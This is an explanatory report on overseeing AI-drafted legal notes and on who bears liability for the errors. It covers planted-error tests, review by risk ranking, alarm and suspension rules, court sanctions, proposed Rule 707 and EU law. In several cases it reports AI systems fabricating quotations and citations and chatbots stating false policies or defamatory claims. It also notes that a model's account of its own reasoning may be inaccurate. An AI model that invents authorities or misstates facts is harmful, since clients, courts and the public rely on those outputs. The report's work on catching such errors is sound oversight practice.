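A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Someone outside the review team takes 40 notes that two solicitors have already found sound, puts one error in each, and adds them to the normal work over about two months. The errors should resemble those the firm found when it tested the product, and should be no more obvious. Planted notes should make up only a few per cent of the total, because reviewers who expect frequent errors will probably look harder than usual. Reviewers should know that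 such tests happen, but not when, and should have only their usual time and tools. The organiser keeps a list of the planted notes and withdraws each one after review so that none reaches a client.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. A firm that tested its reviewers by planting only wrong statements would therefore probably overestimate them.

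Suppose the firm gets these results:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong deadline | 9 of 10 |
| Case misread | 7 of 10 |
| Exception left out | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 40 |

The catch rate is 70 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 55 to 82 per cent. If e is the product's error rate and c the catch rate, the residual error rate, meaning the share of notes still wrong after review, is

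e × (1 − c) = 6% × 0.30 = 1.8%

Across the interval for c, the share of reviewed notes that are wrong ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent. The 6 per cent is also an estimate, based on 12 errors in 200 notes, and allowing for both uncertainties widens the range to roughly 0.9 to 3.7 per cent. If the firm wants the share to be below 2 per cent, it can't yet tell whether it has met that target.

The calculation also assumes that real errors occur in the same mix of types as the planted ones. If 40 per cent of the product's real errors were missing exceptions, 30 per cent misread cases, 20 per cent wrong deadlines and 10 per cent invented cases, reviewers would catch about 57 per cent of them, and the residual rate would be 2.6 per cent. Ten planted errors of each type are too few for precise figures, but they are enough to show which types reviewers need help with. The test would give little information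 about individual reviewers, since each of the eight would see only five planted errors.

Reviewers can also make a sound note worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026) describes a trial with about 100 law students in which some who started with strong memos produced weaker ones after revising them with AI. The firm should also check what its reviewers do to notes without errors. If they introduce errors into one in 200 of these notes, they add nearly half a percentage point to the residual rate.

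### Helping reviewers notice what is missing

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking deposition summaries, where omissions are a particular risk. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. A language model first lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. The system then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines give the amount but don't mention life insurance, so the system marks the citation as insufficient. The reviewer can click through to the transcript and decides what to change.

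The paper demonstrates the tool but doesn't measure whether people find more errors with it. Any fact the model leaves off its list will also be missing from the reviewer's screen. A firm could deliberately omit facts from some summaries, give the list to half of its reviewers and compare how many omissions each half finds.

Research on automatic checkers gives some support to checking a text against a list of facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared clinical notes that lacked one fact with complete versions of the same notes. A model that gave each note a single score rated the incomplete version lower 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When a model listed the facts first and checked them one by one, the figure rose to 79 per cent. These results come from comparing two versions, but a real reviewer has only one. A rule that flagged any note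 without a critical fact caught only 25 per cent of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the complete ones. A list of facts can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still needs to read the source.

### Spending a fixed number of hours

A firm that can't read every note carefully could decide which ones to read by ranking them on how likely they are to be wrong. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested two kinds of ranking on maths problems, using three freely downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered the problems and then judged its own answers. The simpler ranking used the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The other used a probe, a small program trained to predict errors from the model's internal values during that judgement.

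If reviewers have time to check only 5 per cent of answers, choosing them at random would find about 5 per cent of the errors. Choosing them by the model's own score found 8 to 31 per cent, depending on the model and the problems, and choosing them by the probe found 10 to 49 per cent. The probe's 10 per cent came from a test in which Llama 3.1 got 49 per cent of answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have found only about a tenth of the errors.

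Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reads:

e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

R is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed group, and b is the share of answers reviewed. Gemma 3 was wrong on 6.1 per cent of the easier problems, close to the firm's 6 per cent. Using the model's own score to select answers for review caught 26 per cent of those errors and left an error rate of 4.7 per cent among the unreviewed answers. Using the probe caught 49 per cent and left 3.3 per cent.

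Most buyers can't use a probe, because they don't have access to the model's internal values. The probes also ranked answers less well when the researchers applied them to the other set of problems, and did worse than the model's own score in five of six tests. The firm would normally have to use a confidence rating or a second model's opinion instead, after testing it on graded notes.

Suppose the product writes 1,000 notes a month, 60 of them faulty, and the firm has 67 hours for review. Reviewers could spend twenty minutes on each of 200 notes or four minutes on every note. Assume that a twenty-minute review catches 70 per cent of errors and a four-minute review catches 30 per cent. Assume also that the 200 most doubtful notes contain 60 per cent of the faulty ones and the 150 most doubtful contain half.

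| How the firm spends 67 hours | Faulty notes read | Caught | Faulty notes issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, quickly | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 200 at random | 12 | 8 | 52 |
| The 200 most doubtful | 36 | 25 | 35 |
| The 150 most doubtful and 50 of the rest at random | 32 | 22 | 38 |

Reading the most doubtful notes works best under these assumptions, but reading everything quickly would be better if hurried reviewers caught more than 42 per cent of errors. A test with planted errors could show whether they do. Gulati and Wunder's formula leaves out the errors reviewers miss. It puts the error rate among the 800 unread notes at 3 per cent, or 24 notes, but reviewers also miss 11 faulty notes among those they read.

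The mixed plan lets through about three more faulty notes than reading only the most doubtful ones, but it is still the better choice. If reviewers read only doubtful notes, the firm never learns how often the product is wrong when it appears confident. The ranking could stop working after an update, and the only visible sign would be that reviewers found fewer errors, which would look like an improvement. The fifty random notes reviewed each month are too few to reveal much at first, but after six months the firm has 300.

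Ordinary review of unflagged cases can also catch types of error that an AI system is unable to detect, which better flagging cannot do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food assistance payments. When the simulated AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 27. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors, the numbers were 17 and 25. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

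### What to record and recheck

A product that passed its tests in January may be worse by June because the model, the law or the users' questions have changed. Pan and colleagues recommend borrowing from engineering a system of failure reporting, analysis and corrective action, in which staff record each failure, look for its cause and check whether the repair worked. A law firm or library could build one from five parts:

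| Part | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The vendor's log, including the draft, plus the reviewer's changes, time spent and the text issued | Whether the text was right |
| Weekly sample | Issued outputs chosen at random and checked by someone who did not review them before | Rare errors |
| Complaint route | A simple way for clients, students or readers to report a mistake, with the output's reference number | Errors that they don't notice |
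| Incident register | Each confirmed error, its severity, cause, the people affected and the repair | Errors that nobody reported |
| Fixed test set | Questions with agreed answers, rerun at every update | Changes in what users ask |

If the firm keeps both the draft and the issued text, it can tell whether the product or its reviewers have got worse. The firm should also log all outputs, including those that caused no trouble, because a rise from ten complaints in March to twenty in April could mean a worse product or twice as much work. Pan and colleagues show this with tests of self-driving cars, where companies rank differently by the number of times a car left autonomous mode than by the rate per mile. High approval rates are also ambiguous. *From Process to Evidence* notes that when reviewers accept most drafts unchanged, either the tool is reliable or the reviewers are lenient.

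The firm's 200 graded tenancy questions can serve as the fixed test set, provided that the vendor never sees them and a lawyer updates the answers when the law changes. After each system update, the firm should compare the old and new answers question by question. Suppose the number of wrong answers rises from 12 to 14 because nine became wrong and seven became right. That is no real evidence of a decline. If it rises from 12 to 20 because nine became wrong and only one became right, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. The firm should look into even a single new error about a deadline. It should also add past incidents to the set but score them separately, because the added difficult questions would otherwise make each new version look worse.

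A new version can also make different mistakes. Invented citations, for example, increased between versions of ChatGPT. After an update, the firm should therefore repeat a small planting test and recheck any confidence ranking. If the vendor doesn't announce its updates, the firm will have to rely on its own tests to detect when the model has changed.

### An alarm rule

The weekly count of errors will go up and down by chance, so the firm needs to decide in advance which count is high enough to act on. Suppose it checks 100 issued notes a week and normally finds errors in 2 per cent of them. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm at different thresholds:

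| Alarm at | False alarm, rate still 2% | Alarm if the rate rises to 4% | Alarm if it rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 5.1% of weeks | 37% | 72% |
| 6 errors | 1.5% | 21% | 56% |
| 7 errors | 0.4% | 11% | 39% |

With a threshold of six, the firm can expect a false alarm a little less than once a year. It would detect a rise in the error rate to 6 per cent within two weeks about 80 per cent of the time. A rise to 4 per cent would take nearly five weeks to detect on average, by which time clients could have received many faulty notes. To catch smaller rises like this, the firm can add a slower rule, such as an alarm at 16 errors in four weeks. A given four-week total would reach 16 less than 1 per cent of the time if the rate is still 2 per cent, and about half the time if the rate has doubled.

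These figures assume that errors are independent. In the self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found that the monthly counts for two of four companies varied two to three times as much as independent events would. Legal errors could cluster too, for example when one outdated statute affects many notes in the same week. If the firm's weekly counts varied twice as much as independent errors would, false alarms would occur in about 6 per cent of weeks, or three a year, under a common statistical model for clustered counts. After a few months, the firm can compare this estimate with its own records and adjust the threshold.

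Checking 100 notes a week at twenty minutes each takes 33 hours, which is too much for a small firm. The firm could check 25 a week and apply the same threshold every four weeks, but it would take much longer to notice a problem.

### When to suspend use

The firm should decide what will trigger a suspension before it starts using the product, because stopping becomes harder once staff depend on it. A reasonable set of rules would be:

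| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Six or more errors in the weekly sample | Review every note in full, and check another 100 within two days |
| Four or more errors in that second sample | Suspend the product for the affected task |
| An invented case in a filed document, a missed deadline or a dangerous reply to a pupil | Suspend that task the same day |
| An unannounced change of model | Review every note in full until someone has rerun the test set |

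The second sample protects against overreacting. If the true error rate is still 2 per cent, the sample has about a 14 per cent chance of containing four or more errors, but if the rate has risen to 6 per cent, the chance is 86 per cent. A single serious incident doesn't prove that the error rate has risen, but another might do too much harm to justify waiting for more data.

One named person, with a deputy, should have authority to suspend the system's use without calling a meeting. In a law firm this could be the partner responsible for professional standards, and in a school a senior member of staff who did not choose the product. Neither the vendor nor a manager whose budget depends on the savings should make the decision. Any reviewer should be able to pause a task for the rest of the day, but only the named person should be able to restart it.

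Suspension is practical only if staff can still do the work without the product, so the firm should practise working without it for a day or two each year. Before restarting the product, the named person should have either a written account of the cause or a restriction that keeps the product away from the affected questions. They should also have a fresh run of the test set and a new sample below the alarm threshold. The firm also has to use the model version and dates in its log to find the notes it issued while the fault was present, and check them again.

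## Disclosure duties and responsibility for errors

Rechecking old notes limits the damage from a fault, but some of them will already have reached a client or a court, and somebody has to be responsible for the errors. Nobody can say what inside the model produced those errors. Courts and legislators have mostly managed without knowing, because they ask what people and companies did, including who signed the document, how the signer checked it, who relied on it and what that person lost.

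### The lawyer who signs

Lawyers who sign a court document are responsible for everything in it, whatever tools they used to write it. American courts applied this rule many times in 2026. Their decisions differ mainly in which factors reduced or increased the punishment.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. For example, it said a court had reversed a sanctions award when that court had upheld it. The lawyer first told the judges that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges searched the case summaries on the free databases she named and could not find the quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using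 AI, but they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

The judges never established which product generated the quotations or why. They compared the brief with the cases. Because the lawyer did not describe any checks, they concluded that she had made none. Elrod writes that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had accepted responsibility instead of being evasive.

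The lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) did accept responsibility, and arguably fared worse. He was representing a defendant at public expense in an appeal against a drug-trafficking sentence, and prepared the brief with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, and he spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious partly because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority the brief cited was real, but three quotations were false and two rulings were misdescribed.

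He admitted all this and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline, because he was responsible for the case and had not checked the citations himself. It did not help him that the cases existed, that a trusted company sold the product or that he had delegated part of the work to staff. His client had to wait for another lawyer to write new briefs.

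In the autumn, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that all three lawyers responsible for a brief with invented authorities had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. The judge seems to have spared him the sanction because of his late involvement and his candour.

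Kegler Brown, an American law firm, compares *Farris* with a decision of another federal appeals court from the same week. It concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to punish a failure. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in a New York case imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A lawyer's firm can also be liable. Mealey's' *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) describes a state appeals court that fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500.

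News From The States reports that the Arizona Court of Appeals held that even an unintentional invented citation is unjustifiable, and that the court gave the same warning to people representing themselves. In England, the Divisional Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), and said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make lawyers comply.

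A small fine alone may do little to deter lawyers from citing authorities they have not read. Reading the authorities behind 20 citations takes about five hours, or $1,500 at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. A $2,500 fine would outweigh the saving from skipping this work only if courts caught more than 60 per cent of the lawyers who did so. Losing a client's case or being named in a published opinion is probably a stronger deterrent.

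Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check citations. In the *Noland* appeal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 over invented citations but refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had missed the citations. ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language about lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false citations.

### Declaring AI use or declaring a check

Some courts want filings to state whether a lawyer used AI, and others want a statement that somebody checked the cited authorities. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court received thirteen public comments, many of which argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website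 instead.

These statements differ in how far a judge can test them.

| Statement | What could show that it is false | What the filing alone can't show |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not use AI" | An admission, a log, a careless file name | That the statement is true |
| "A person checked every authority" | An invented case or quotation | That anyone checked a brief without errors |
| "Every authority exists and supports our point" | Opening the authorities | Which side is right where a case has two fair readings |

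A statement about AI use is the hardest to verify, because readers cannot tell from a well-written paragraph who or what wrote it. What counts as use is also unclear. A lawyer may read the AI summary above a legal database's search results and then draft the argument alone. If courts treat this as AI use, nearly every filing may soon carry the same statement, which would not help judges decide where to look for errors. A lawyer prepared to mislead the court, as in *Fletcher*, might not disclose AI use even though careful lawyers would.

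A statement that somebody checked the authorities is better because a false quotation is strong evidence against it. But accurate citations don't prove that anyone checked them, since the model may have got them right. A court can verify the citations without any statement. Such a statement might still prompt a hurried lawyer to read the authorities, though the lawyer in *Fletcher* had already signed a brief that she was obliged to check.

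Elrod writes that the existing rules are well equipped for these cases, but also that the problem is getting worse. Both can be true if the rules punish errors well but prevent them poorly. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit became suspicious and took the more practical step of ordering the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis. A court could similarly require every filing to include a link to each case and the sentence relied on, so that a clerk could check the quotations by text search. The rule would have to accept free databases, or it would price out people without a lawyer.

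The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue standing orders on AI, although lawyers who cite invented cases there should expect sanctions.

The Sixth Circuit lists steps that lawyers may need to consider, including telling clients about AI use or getting their consent, protecting confidential information and billing fairly. Disclosure may matter to a client even if every citation in a memo is right, for example because the memo took twenty minutes instead of three hours.

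### When the output is itself evidence

A party can also offer a model's output in court as proof of a fact. For example, a college defending an expulsion might submit a program's report that AI probably wrote a student's essay. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, and that it rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

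If an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 covers the AI too. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who only "pressed the button". The administrator who uploaded the student's essay would be such a witness. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

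Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would have required "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, if Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a witness. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, and the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples.

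#### The objections

The committee received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, feared that courts would start to apply stricter requirements to location data and surveillance footage, which they now admit routinely.

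Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to satisfy the rule. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 was sufficient and that the proposal addressed speculative needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Recent cases support both sides. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed a mail theft trial in which the victim had mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but an appeals court accepted her evidence that it did because she had first tested it on a parcel to her brother. In a drug trafficking case, a judge refused to admit messages that European police had decrypted with software, because the prosecution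 offered only a general certificate about their origin. The second case suggests that existing rules on authenticity can keep out doubtful output. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replies that those rules set a low standard and are not really about reliability.

#### The revised draft and opaque systems

The committee rewrote the rule to address some of these objections. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, keeps the four requirements, and adds a duty to give the other side reasonable notice. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof.

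Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system, and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. A judge would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side could examine the system. An institution can collect most of this evidence without looking inside the model.

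Scholars disagree on whether tests should be enough for a court to admit an AI system's output. Jurs and DeVito (2024), excerpted in the committee's papers, argue that a court must assess the method and not just its results, and should therefore exclude the output of neural networks. They describe a program that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright label that appeared only on the horse pictures. A validation study using pictures from the same source would have shown a low error rate without revealing the problem.

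Feigenson and Carney (2025) would accept good independent testing in place of an explanation. They borrow computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's question of whether you would rather trust a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights without an explanation. Most people would choose the second, but 100 safe flights only rule out a crash rate above about 3 per cent. Feigenson and Carney say that sufficiently rigorous tests of generative AI do not yet appear to exist. The draft note calls for tests that resemble the case. Such tests answer part of the objection about horses, provided that they also vary misleading features such as the label.

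Courts already ask similar questions when an expert uses AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked a calculation of damages with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. The New York court tried the calculation itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert's opinion on damages partly because he could not explain how one program had scored the patents. The court also objected to his use of a second program, which he did understand, because he could not justify the weight he gave to its inputs.

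#### Where the proposal stands

The advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first and help decide whether any rule was needed. According to Proskauer, the Standing Committee, which oversees the process, also decided on 3 and 4 June not to act for now and sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

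The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary and how to make it workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. By contrast, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

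### Courts, schools and law firms under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on listed "high-risk" uses. In education, these include deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. The list also covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not systems that help a law firm do the same research for a client. A vendor could therefore have to meet the requirements for a product it sells to courts but not for a similar one it sells to firms.

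These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, will then have to document it, manage its risks and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. A school or court that uses the system will have to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It will also have to tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies will have to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

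Institutions can take on more duties when they use an AI system for a purpose its provider did not intend. For example, a school that uses a general chatbot to mark coursework may be changing the product's intended purpose. It could then take on the provider's duties, including producing technical documentation, which few schools could do.

The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. One of its examples is a program that checks a teacher's finished marking for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. An exam body that used a model only to pick out examiners' marks for a second look might qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so the exam body would need legal advice on whether its model's use of candidates' data counts as profiling.

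The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. An English exam body that uses AI to mark the scripts of candidates in Madrid could therefore fall under it.

Some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that computers can detect, although the amendment gave systems already on the market some extra time. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper with ordinary editing can therefore publish such an article without a label. None of these duties requires a law firm to tell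 a court that AI helped draft a brief.

### The right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the institution that made a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An exam body could do this without tracing how the model's weights produced a mark. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

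The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found that she might not be able to pay. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

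For a credit score based on a handful of figures, rerunning the system with altered data could show clearly how a change affects the result. This is much harder for an essay, because an essay can change in far more ways and the effect of a new paragraph depends on the rest. The ruling also refers to principles "actually applied", and nobody can yet state those for a language model. The court said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a body that lets such a model decide alone takes a legal risk that no test can remove. The model's own account of its reasons may not be accurate enough to help.

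Exam candidates can probably use this right if a model alone decides their marks, since the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data. The rule on automated decisions would not apply if a human examiner really decides the mark, but it might still apply if the examiner simply approves whatever the model proposes.

### When software counts as a defective product

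A person harmed by a faulty product can often claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI systems, and covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. With an opaque system, the first and last of these could be nearly impossible, so the directive makes them easier:

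1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
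4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the directive's introductory text, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

The directive would not help someone with a bad brief or a wrong mark. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A client who loses a case suffers a purely financial loss, and a student who misses a university place loses an opportunity. Under the directive's introductory text, pure economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves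 give rise to a claim. Only individuals can claim, so a law firm could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

If an AI tutoring product's replies encouraged a pupil to self-harm and the pupil was injured or developed a recognised psychiatric condition, the family might have a claim against the vendor. The family would not have to show why the model wrote those replies.

For financial losses, people have to rely on national law. A client can sue the firm for breach of contract or negligence, and the firm can then try to recover the money from its vendor if their contract allows it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

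### What a chatbot tells the public

Information services usually do not sign anything, but they can still be responsible for what a chatbot tells their users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

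Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

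The airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible because the answer was on its website and was wrong, and a customer had reasonably relied on it. A small claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would fit a council whose chatbot misstates the council's deadline for an application.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, soon established that the story was untrue and did not publish it. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no harm for which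 he could recover damages.

Warnings therefore helped OpenAI defend itself against a claim over an answer that only one person read and that he or she didn't believe. They would probably help less where users have good reason to trust the answer, as Air Canada's customer did, or where the falsehood reaches the public. In 2025 a court in Hamburg granted an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted, from its own account on the social network X, a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. A library with a chatbot on its website can't safely assume that a disclaimer will protect it, particularly when the question is about the library's own services.

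### Who discloses and who pays

Disclosure duties and losses from errors often fall on different people. The table shows who usually bears each under the rules described above, but contracts, insurance and local rules can change this.

| Who | What they must disclose | To whom | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer filing in a US federal court | AI use only if a local rule or a judge requires it | The court | The lawyer, and sometimes the firm, pays sanctions; the client may suffer delay or lose the case |
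| Party whose expert relies on AI in a US federal court | The basis for the opinion and evidence that the method is reliable | The judge and the other side | The party, if the judge excludes the opinion |
| Court in the EU using AI to research or apply the law | From 2 December 2027, that a high-risk system helps to decide; an explanation on request | The people affected | The losing party, unless an appeal corrects the error |
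| School or exam body in the EU using AI to mark | The same from 2 December 2027; already, the logic of significant decisions that are fully automated | The candidate | The candidate, unless an appeal succeeds; the institution pays for re-marking |
| Law firm in the EU using AI for research | Nothing specific to courts or clients under the AI Act | Does not apply | The client at first; the firm if it was negligent or broke its contract |
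| Provider of a public chatbot in the EU | That the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | The user | The organisation that offers the chatbot, if a court follows *Moffatt*; otherwise the user |
| Publisher of AI text on public matters in the EU | That AI generated it, unless a person reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | Readers | The publisher, if the text is unlawful, for example defamatory; otherwise the readers who relied on it |
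| Manufacturer of software sold in the EU from 9 December 2026 | Relevant evidence, once a claim is plausible and a court orders it | The claimant | The manufacturer, for injury and for damage to private property or data; not for a bad brief or a wrong mark |
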